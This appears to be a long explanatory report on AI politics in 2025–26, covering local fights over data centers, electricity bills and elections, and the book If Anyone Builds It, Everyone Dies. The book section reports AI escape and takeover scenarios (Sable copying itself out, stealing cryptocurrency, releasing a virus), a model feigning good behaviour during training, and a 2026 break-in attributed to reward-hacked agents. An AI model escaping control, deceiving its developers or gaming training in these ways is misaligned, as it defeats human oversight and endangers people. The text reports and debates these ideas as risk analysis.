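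In Tech Justice Law's announcement of its October 2026 suits, Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer for two of the adult plaintiffs, said that "the AI arms race must be stopped". In the same announcement, Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, called AI "beneficial to humanity" and expected it to help cure cancer, but objected to it talking to children.

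## Local opposition to data centers

A data center is a building full of computers that run software, including AI, for people elsewhere. In the United States, local authorities mostly decide where data centers can be built, so residents have more power over these buildings than over anything else AI companies do. Residents who object to a data center can sometimes stop it in one council meeting, while families who sue a chatbot company may wait years for a verdict.

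### What a data center needs

A data center's main requirement is electricity. A large one can draw hundreds of megawatts, and some that AI companies are planning would draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. One gigawatt is about as much as 800,000 average American homes use. The chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporating water does this cheaply. Systems that recirculate water or rely on air use much less water but usually more electricity. A big site can also take up hundreds of acres, partly for substations, backup generators and sometimes its own power plant.

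A data center serves chatbot users all over the world, but its neighbors live with the noise, the power lines and the demand for water. In return, the area gets construction work and tax revenue, although governments often waive some of the taxes to attract developers. Data centers create few permanent jobs. Project Blue, a planned data center near Tucson, Arizona, promised 180 for a $3.6 billion investment, or $20 million per job. Residents also suspect that they will pay for the new power equipment. One resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said the cost "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers, according to Fortune (2026).

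### Disputes in Arizona, Virginia and Ohio

Beale Infrastructure wanted to build Project Blue on 290 acres outside Tucson, reportedly for Amazon Web Services. In June 2025, Pima County agreed to sell Beale the land on condition that the city annex it, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. Annexation would have given the site access to city water (AZ Luminaria, 2025). Beale promised the project would be "net water positive", meaning it would pay for enough conservation or new supply to replace more water than it consumed. The plan also included $100 million to expand the city's system for reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater.

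Thousands of residents turned out against Tucson's Project Blue data center, according to the No Desert Data Center Coalition (2025). City council member Kevin Dahl objected to the project's water and energy use and its effect on air quality, and wrote that he didn't believe the "water positive" promise (Dahl, *Position on Project Blue*). Secrecy added to the opposition, and Tucson Agenda's *RIP Project Blue* reports that every council member denounced the confidentiality that Amazon and its representatives had demanded. On August 6 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations and began drafting rules for large water users and data centers (Western Water, *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal*, 2025).

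The project continued after the vote. Council member Nikki Lee had warned that rejecting it "removes us from the process entirely", because Beale had other possible sites in the area (New Project Media's *ZONING*). Mayor Regina Romero also expected an attempt to build outside the city limits, as Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson council blocks Amazon data center after public outcry* reported. Beale kept pursuing the county site and switched to a cooling design that did not need the city's water. In December, state regulators approved the project's electricity supply. The council protected the city's water but gave up the $100 million and most of its influence over the project.

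Prince William County, Virginia, had a larger and slower dispute. Two developers, QTS and Compass, planned the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway beside a Civil War battlefield. Opponents objected to the noise, the strain on the power grid, and possible damage to the environment and historic sites. They filed at least three lawsuits. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reports that a judge dismissed one in October 2024 and that the plaintiffs appealed. In August 2025 a judge sided with residents and voided the county's rezoning of the land because officials had not given proper public notice.

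The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February 2026, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by November, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The vote mattered because another developer could have used the same land. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected an agreement for two data centers and a gas-fired power plant by a similar margin.

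### How many projects opponents have stopped

Most figures on blocked projects come from Data Center Watch, part of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. It searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for large projects that have run into opposition. It counts a project as blocked if officials refuse permission or the developer withdraws because of local opposition, and as delayed if opposition or regulation disrupts the schedule but the developer keeps trying. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, so it benefits if the opposition looks important, though it calls its research objective and nonpartisan.

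The last row of the table comes from a different firm, Relae, which counted only cancellations.

| Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | – | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | – | $152–156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 (Relae) | 16 | $64 billion |

Fortune (2026) reports that the 20 projects in the second quarter of 2025 were two-thirds of those that Data Center Watch was tracking. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two totals for the year, $152 billion and at least $156 billion, and calls the second half a turning point. However, if the quarterly and annual figures count projects the same way, nearly two-thirds of the year's value came in the second quarter. The evidence for a turning point is the spread of opposition groups, lawsuits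 and moratoriums (temporary bans), not the value of the projects.

Disruption fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 outright cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of these projects, and developers withdrew the other five.

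A few huge projects make up most of the dollar totals. Of the $64 billion in the first count, only $18 billion was for blocked projects, and $14 billion of that was for a single plan in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew the plan in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the withdrawn plan still counts as blocked. The Digital Gateway accounts for more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects.

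Opposition is also only one reason for delays, as Data Center Watch acknowledges. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due that year would open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside community opposition. Sightline's database contained only nine canceled projects at the time, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026). The count of 75 for that quarter therefore probably consists mostly of delays, some of which would have happened without opposition.

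### What data centers do to electricity bills

The best evidence on electricity bills comes from PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. It serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

A grid needs enough power plants for the hottest afternoon of the year, even if some stand idle the rest of the time. PJM therefore holds capacity auctions, in which the owners of power plants promise to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Roughly speaking, every accepted plant then gets the price of the most expensive offer accepted. When plants are scarce, a small increase in expected demand can raise the price sharply, and customers pay the higher price for all the capacity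 they need, not just the extra.

PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. It has since stayed at the maximum that federal regulators allow. For the year starting in June 2028, the price is $325, and PJM still secured 6,831 megawatts less capacity than it wanted (PJM, 2026).

Suppose that a household needs 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 megawatts, when the grid is under most strain, and that its utility passes on the auction price in full:

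monthly capacity cost = $325 × 0.003 × 30 days ≈ $29

At the old price of $29 per megawatt per day, the same household would have paid less than $3 a month. According to Utility Dive, Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, attributes 38 percent of the charges in the latest auction to data centers, or about $11 of the household's $29 monthly charge. A second estimate is similar. The monitor calculated that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale power prices in the first seven months of 2026, so a household using 0.9 megawatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 extra.

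Actual bills differ because many utilities own power plants or buy power under long-term contracts, which protects their customers from auction prices. The monitor's estimate also leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of new power lines. But data centers are not the only cause of higher prices. Utility Dive (2026) reports that PJM's wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, to $116.53. Even if the whole $10.48 were new, it would account for less than 30 percent of the increase.

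The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges over four auctions to data centers. The largest amount was $9.33 billion in the first of these auctions, for 2025–26, a figure S&P Global (2026) also cites. The total would have been higher without the price limit, which the monitor estimates saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions that used it (Utility Dive).

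Some versions of the claim are exaggerated. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) put the cost of forecasts for unbuilt data centers at $47 billion over three years, which is roughly the total of all capacity charges in those three auctions. The monitor attributed about half of that total to data centers. But in the auction the article describes, speculative forecasts of future data centers raised prices by 61 percent, while existing data centers and those with firm commitments raised them by 4 percent. People may therefore be paying for data centers that never open. In November 2026 the monitor and the states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

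Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found almost the opposite effect. The American Public Power Association reports that electricity prices, after inflation, fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where demand shrank. This is probably because much of a grid's cost is fixed. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents. If a data center raises sales to 11 billion without requiring new equipment, each has to cover only about 9 cents.

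The two findings describe different conditions. New demand can lower prices while a grid has spare capacity, but raises them once the grid runs short, as PJM's has. The laboratory's data also end in 2024, before PJM's higher auction prices took effect. And the average price across all customers can fall even if no household's rate does, because large users, who usually pay less per kilowatt-hour, are buying a bigger share of the power. There is therefore good evidence that data centers raise bills in PJM's region in 2025 and 2026, but this was not true of the country as a whole a few years earlier.

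### How much water they use

The national figures on water are less alarming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. That is 48 million gallons a day, equal to about 0.1 percent of the roughly 39 billion gallons that public water systems supply daily. Generating the data centers' electricity consumed roughly 12 times as much water as cooling them did, mostly at power plants elsewhere. Both figures have probably grown with the industry since then.

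One widely read estimate of a data center's water use was about a thousand times too high. In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book critical of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Chile could use over a thousand times as much water as the local population. After the blogger Andy Masley questioned the figure, Hao acknowledged an error in the units behind it. With the correct units, the data center would still have used a lot of water for one building, about as much as the local population.

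National averages for water use are a poor guide to a data center's effect in a dry place. Project Blue would have needed about 780,000 gallons a day, as much as 2,600 American households using a typical 300 gallons each. Tucson has more than half a million people, so the project would have increased demand only slightly, and Beale had promised to rely mainly on reclaimed water. But Tucson is a desert city that has spent decades saving water, and residents had only Beale's word that it would replace what it used. In a smaller community, one data center could strain the whole water system. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project.

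### The November 2025 elections

Higher PJM prices reached customers in June 2025, when bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent. That November, the Democrat Mikie Sherrill won the governor's race there after promising to declare a state of emergency over electricity costs. In Virginia, another Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, won the governorship after arguing that data centers should pay more of the cost of their power. In Georgia, Democrats won around 60 percent of the vote to unseat two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity rates.

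Data Center Watch says that data centers influenced the elections in all three states. The claim is best supported in Georgia, where candidates for the commission had little to campaign on except electricity, and Georgia Power's customers had faced repeated rate increases. Virginia's voters also had more experience with data centers than voters in any other state, and had made them an election issue before. In November 2024, the town of Warrenton voted out every council member on the ballot who had supported an Amazon data center.

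But Democrats did well almost everywhere that November, including in places where data centers were not an issue, and much of this was a reaction to President Trump. Georgia's electricity bills had risen largely because of fuel prices and the cost of two new nuclear reactors, so people who voted against expensive electricity may not have been thinking about data centers. Even those who blamed data centers may not have been worried about AI. The results are reasonable evidence that electricity bills mattered to voters, but they don't show much about what voters thought of AI.

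### The politics in 2026

State politicians responded quickly. In the first six weeks of 2026 they filed more than 300 bills on data centers. Maine fell one House vote short of becoming the first state to ban new ones. New York's governor later imposed a year-long moratorium on the largest data centers. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused new connections to the grid and ordered an audit. Trump took the other side, saying communities that opposed data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

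On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data center development. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 measures, of which the side that wanted limits won 40. Lundry defines the measures more broadly and counts 46 wins out of 47 for that side, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted on a rule requiring an independent review of large industrial projects. Many of the places voted because residents had already organized against data centers, so the results don't represent the country.

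Exit polls covered a wider range of voters, and in both the NBC and CBS polls, 76 percent opposed a data center in their own community. In the CBS poll, majorities of Democrats (87 percent), independents (78 percent) and Republicans (62 percent) were opposed.

Estimates of how much this affected people's votes depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their choice for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The polling firm TrueDot.ai asked for the single most important issue, and 3 percent chose data centers, which came 14th out of 15. TrueDot also split its 1,952 respondents randomly into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half to say first whether those positions had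 influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI paid for this poll and had reason to prefer a low figure, but the 33 percent figure is probably closer to the truth because that half had an easy way to say no.

Democrats who campaigned against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. As in 2025, Democrats gained across the country, so it is hard to tell how much the issue helped them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), published before the vote, found limited evidence that data centers consistently decide elections. Lundry considers 2026 an election about the cost of living, and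 data centers the one cause of high prices that people could vote against directly. By late November, some leading House Democrats wanted a national moratorium.

### Whether people object to AI or to a large neighbor

The energy journalist John Egan thinks that most opponents have no particular objection to the technology. He compares them to people who fought fracking, wind farms and power lines over land, water, noise and the cost of electricity. The most common reasons Data Center Watch found were similar: utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. The early disputes are also consistent with Egan's view. In June 2023, when most people had known about ChatGPT for only a few months, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two officials over a data center.

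A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters evenly split on data centers in the country as a whole, with 40 percent in support and 40 percent opposed, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. If dislike of AI were the main reason for opposition, location should hardly matter, since a chatbot is the same wherever its computers are. In March 2026, Gallup found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as disapproval of data centers in general, but the Stockton University poll suggests that general opposition is much lower than local opposition.

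But AI does seem to add to the opposition. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harms from AI, slightly more than the 13 percent who chose water. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) includes AI's threat to jobs among the reasons for the opposition. Some towns have also acted before any developer sent them a proposal. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026 after developers approached nearby communities. A better test would be to describe the same building to two random groups, as a data center for AI to one and for streaming films to the other, but none of these polls did so.

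Local opposition probably raised the salience of AI more than it raised concern about it. Data Center Watch had found 142 opposition groups by March 2025, 396 by the end of that year and 833 by the end of March 2026. The first count covered only 28 states, so part of the early growth may reflect a wider search. But most of the growth came after YouGov's measure of negative expectations had leveled off in mid-2025. The jump in PJM's prices reached customers in June, too late to have contributed much to the earlier rise in those expectations. By 2026, though, people in dozens of towns could vote on something connected with AI, which hardly any Americans had been able to do before.

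Some opponents were angry mainly about being ignored. In TrueDot's poll, 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent said the data centers themselves had. Tucson's council members had similarly complained about the secrecy surrounding Project Blue.

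## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025, six weeks after Tucson's council rejected Project Blue. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill every human being, and they ask governments to stop the most advanced AI development everywhere.

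Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, a former Microsoft and Google employee, is its president. From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build superintelligence safely, but Yudkowsky came to think that humanity would not solve the problem in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a 2022 April Fool's Day post, ostensibly a joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". MIRI has since focused on warning policymakers and the public. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in *The New York Times*, opens with Yudkowsky giving a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill the reporter.

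### The argument

Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, describes a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. Without its many parables, the argument has four steps:

1. Companies grow AI models instead of designing them line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the model will do.
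2. Training does not give developers precise control over what a model comes to want. It rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior during training.
3. A superintelligence would pursue its own goals and win any conflict with people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, including those that people need to survive.
4. There would be no second attempt. Researchers can learn from mistakes with weak models, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake with a model able to defeat humanity.

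*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as one example of a model whose inner workings nobody can read. xAI found a faulty update that it could switch off, but it evidently hadn't foreseen how Grok would react to that update, so the example still partly supports the point.

The book supports its claim about wanting by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people ended up wanting ice cream and sex with contraception. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten retells the book's stories about Mink, an imaginary AI trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat all day. In another, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. In a third, gibberish triggers its sense of a good conversation more strongly than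 real conversation does, much as opioids affect people. In every version, Mink seems well behaved during training because that keeps its makers happy.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how. They compare such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human opponent, even without playing well enough to predict its moves. They illustrate one possibility with the story of Sable, an AI that secretly copies itself out of its company, steals cryptocurrency to rent computers, and releases a virus that gives people cancer. People desperate for cures give Sable enormous computing power, and it becomes superintelligent and no longer needs them.

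None of this predicts when anyone will build superintelligence. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of responses, reports that the commentator Matthew Yglesias doubted it was imminent and found the book's near-zero odds of survival hard to believe. But he agreed that creating it with current knowledge would be profoundly dangerous.

The argument needs all four steps, so its strength depends on how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true:

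chance of extinction by this route = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Someone who gives each of the argument's four steps even odds ends up with about a 6 percent chance of extinction, and someone who gives each step 70 percent ends up with 24 percent. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of survival at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. To be 98 percent sure of extinction, they would need to be about 99.5 percent sure of every step. It is therefore easy to doubt their confidence, but much harder to arrive at a risk low enough to ignore. Alexander, whose own estimate is below 25 percent, similarly thinks that people who multiply such probabilities honestly will struggle to get below a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full disaster within a decade.

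### Whether current models have good values

Chatbots usually behave decently, which some critics take as evidence that training controls a model's values better than the book claims. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies language models, has become more optimistic over the past few years, mostly because of how real models behave. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with the wrong values won't let anyone fix them. Janus thinks that if developers get an AI's values close enough to right, the AI may want to correct the remaining errors. Janus admits that nobody can yet fully explain why Yudkowsky is wrong, and calls the phenomenon "grace". Mowshowitz takes Janus to mean that great skill could produce good values, but ordinary commercial training won't.

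Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, endorsed the book but disagrees with Yudkowsky about the solution. He thinks the danger comes from giving a superintelligence a fixed goal, so developers should build one whose goals are stable but not fixed. He concedes that this is hard to define. Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose preferences changed inconsistently would rewrite itself to become consistent and end up with fixed goals.

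If a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, the book's supporters and critics would both expect to see polite chatbots, so good behavior may not settle whether the book is right. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work, considers such predictions unfalsifiable. Its essay, reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

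Bad behavior is more informative, and there were many examples in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI blamed mainly on cheating that its training had rewarded, supports the claim that developers don't get exactly what they want from training. It is much weaker evidence that a model would develop goals incompatible with human survival, because the agents were still trying to do well on their assigned test.

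### Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

Alexander objects mainly to how suddenly Sable changes. In the story, a fictional technique makes the AI far more intelligent when it runs on many chips at once, so it goes from safe to dangerous almost overnight. Alexander thinks this assumption unfairly favors the book's argument. He expects many competing AIs to improve over several years, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. He is comparing the book with his own work, since he helped write *AI 2027*, where the danger develops over months of testing.

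The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that all human influence has to come early, since people might have a long time to observe AIs and reward the ones that behave well. Mowshowitz replied that this influence would shrink quickly once AI was far more capable than people, and that rewards would then make little difference to the outcome.

MIRI has some historical evidence for abrupt change. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professional players of the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing itself millions of times. An AI learning to run a laboratory or outwit a government would get slower and more ambiguous feedback.

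The evidence since publication mostly favors the gradual view. AI has improved fast, but METR and others could track its progress, and the first serious incidents did limited damage. Extra time helps only if companies use it well, though, and Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to waste it.

### Evolution and general intelligence

In a response titled "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?", Hanson objected to the book's comparison with evolution. He argued that if nobody can predict what a mind will want once its circumstances change, the same reasoning would seem to count against humanity's distant descendants too. He thinks a mind's training does reveal something about its later desires, and that joy is probably common among possible minds. Mowshowitz replied that the book claims only that training reveals little, and added that a universe of happy machines might still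 have no value to him.

Evolution also differs from AI training in ways that help developers. Natural selection has no foresight and can't inspect a brain. Developers can choose the training examples, test a model in thousands of invented situations, and retrain it within weeks. However, people's taste for sugar caused little trouble until factories made sugar cheap, and a superintelligence would likewise have options that no test could safely offer it. The comparison shows that this kind of failure is possible, but one example isn't enough to estimate how likely it is.

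The AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project's *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026) rejects the premise that general intelligence exists, which it considers a pseudoscientific idea inherited from IQ testing. But the book's argument doesn't require a single underlying trait. A machine that was better than people at hacking, persuasion, engineering and planning would be just as dangerous if these were four unrelated skills.

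### The proposed halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that bans further progress towards superintelligence, possibly with exceptions for narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By Alexander's account, anyone with a large stock of AI chips would have to admit inspectors, and people without a license could own perhaps fewer than ten. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because it would gradually make the chip limits useless. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take

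10,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 10 chips

which is close to what an unlicensed person could own.

If a country outside the treaty built a forbidden data center, the members would bomb it, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Alexander considers this fairly standard arms control but thinks the authors made themselves easy to attack by dwelling on it. He wanted more on how to persuade rival powers to sign. The authors ask leaders to declare themselves open to a treaty, and everyone else to vote, protest and talk to people they know. They expect the ban to last for decades, and tentatively suggest using the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem.

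Even some sympathetic readers doubted the book's plan. Yglesias found the book unpersuasive on solutions, and Steven Levy of *Wired* thought its proposals even less plausible than extinction by software. MIRI worked out some of the details in an annotated draft treaty released with the book and a fuller draft agreement that followed (MIRI, 2025). In October, a much broader group signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition but did not require signatories to accept the book's whole argument.

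### Sales and reviews

The book entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of October 5, 2025 at number eight, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an unofficial copy of the list. It was seventh for print and e-books combined. *Publishers Weekly* ranked it 13th in a list carried by WTOP's *US Best Sellers Books PW*, but five of the 12 titles above it were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the *Times* ranks separately.

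Neither the publisher nor MIRI appears to have released total sales. Pre-orders stood at about 5,000 at one point, and MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* celebrates the ranking as something a large part of the LessWrong community had "tried really hard" to achieve. MIRI (2026) acknowledges that the book might never have made the list without this help. The ranking is therefore a better measure of how organized the book's supporters were than of public interest.

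Critics disagreed sharply about the book. *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible listed it among the best of 2025. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times* of London, found it compelling and could see no way to avoid the outcome it describes. In *The Guardian*, Shariatmadari's (2025) *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

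*The Atlantic* ran an edited excerpt of the book, then a review by Adam Becker, who called the authors earnest but "just wrong" and said they had failed to make a scientific case. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found the book thoughtful but deeply flawed and considered the situation less worrying than it claims. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it for the *New York Times*, likened it to a Scientology manual and complained that it never defines superintelligence or intelligence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that it defines them on pages 4 and 20.

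Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, declined to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because qualified experts disagree and the book relies so much on parables and science fiction. The project accepted the book's account of why the industry continues despite the danger, including the money at stake and people's tendency to underestimate disasters. This is a reasonable position for a reader without technical training, and it may be close to how much of the public sees the issue.

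### The dispute over bluntness

Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the title of his book with Soares would "maybe" turn some people off. He thought someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

When Alexander was helping distribute grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with better connections. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people in the field, including Alexander, are less certain of disaster and speak cautiously, partly to stay on good terms with companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might turn against AI if someone made the case plainly. Each side says what it sincerely believes and also thinks this is the better publicity strategy, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

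The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish defended the authors, arguing that they would do the world a disservice if they hid how confident they were. Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, would still add "probably" to the title. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who agreed with the message, found the style painful to read.

Some people who doubted the title's claim still engaged with the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI center, was skeptical that AI would cause extinction but wrote that the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration. But the publisher chose which endorsements to print, so they can't show how a typical skeptic reacted. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called the title hyperbolic and said the book had not been on his reading list, but he reviewed it.

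Neither of the two most relevant studies settles the dispute. Soares's audience at Harvard became more worried after hearing him, but nobody gave a similar audience a milder version of the talk. The Engagious focus groups responded well to an argument that left catastrophe until last, but they did not hear the book's argument for comparison. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the same case in either blunt or cautious language, then question them again months later.

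MIRI has since tried a gentler approach alongside the blunt one. In spring 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. According to its *Announcing* (2026), MIRI hopes readers who come for these subjects will be more willing to consider the long-term danger.

### Influence on politicians and the public

The book attracted prominent supporters on both the left and the right, including the television host Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Soares appeared on Bannon's podcast around the book's release (MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day*, 2025). In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy at a congressional hearing, and the next month he cited it when announcing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed his proposal but noted that it was only a domestic bill, whereas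 the book calls for international action.

Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. On April 30 Sanders hosted an online forum on AI's threat to human existence and called for countries to cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons. He told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. MIRI says that several members of Congress privately credited the book with influencing their thinking, but this is impossible to check.

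The book can't have had enough readers to move a national poll on their own. Even 100,000 American adult readers, probably a generous estimate, would be only about 0.04 percent of the adult population. The authors' interviews reached millions, so most of any effect must have come from the interviews. However, YouGov found almost no change in concern about extinction between June 2025 and April 2026.

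MIRI wrote in December 2025 that mainstream coverage of the industry routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that strangers seemed much more aware of the issue. But in 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Both impressions come from people who follow AI closely, so neither is a good guide to what other people were discussing.

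The subject became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) credited his resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention. MIRI (2026) wrote that "The global conversation on AI has begun" and linked this to Coxon, the executives' calls for a slowdown and the incidents with rogue agents. Its summary did not mention the book. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares already had a detailed answer, so their book may have become more useful once other events made people want one.

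The book's most important readers may also be too few to appear in polls. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had written a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction to teach clear thinking. Alexander considered it a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, but now believes it drew many talented students into AI safety, some of whom admit this only in private. A book that recruits a few hundred researchers or congressional staff could have a large effect without changing average opinion.

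### What the authors and their supporters did in 2026

MIRI's communications team grew from five people to 13 by March 2026. The institute had hoped to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 but raised just over $1.8 million. It later received some generous donations. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which had made a popular video about *AI 2027*, released one about the book's arguments and disaster scenario.

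Soares argued the book's case on campuses and television. He was due to speak at the University of Texas in February at the invitation of Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who had endorsed the book. He also joined a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence. Campaigners organized a march in San Francisco on March 21 to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major laboratory did the same. MIRI encouraged its supporters to attend and announced that Soares would speak. In June it urged them to ask their representatives to support an international halt.

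For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 e-books and argued that events had moved closer to its warnings, citing that summer's rogue agents. The same week, Soares (2026) made his case in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* on the news site Zeteo, which promised a reply from the technology critic Paris Marx the next day.

The German edition came out that autumn. Linß (2026) reviewed it for a German news agency in *Maschine gegen Mensch* and was disturbed by how much of the Sable story matched reality. A year earlier, Alexander had dismissed the story as unnecessarily dramatic science fiction.

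## The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, five weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions were met: scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and there was "strong public buy-in". People could sign it without accepting the book's argument.

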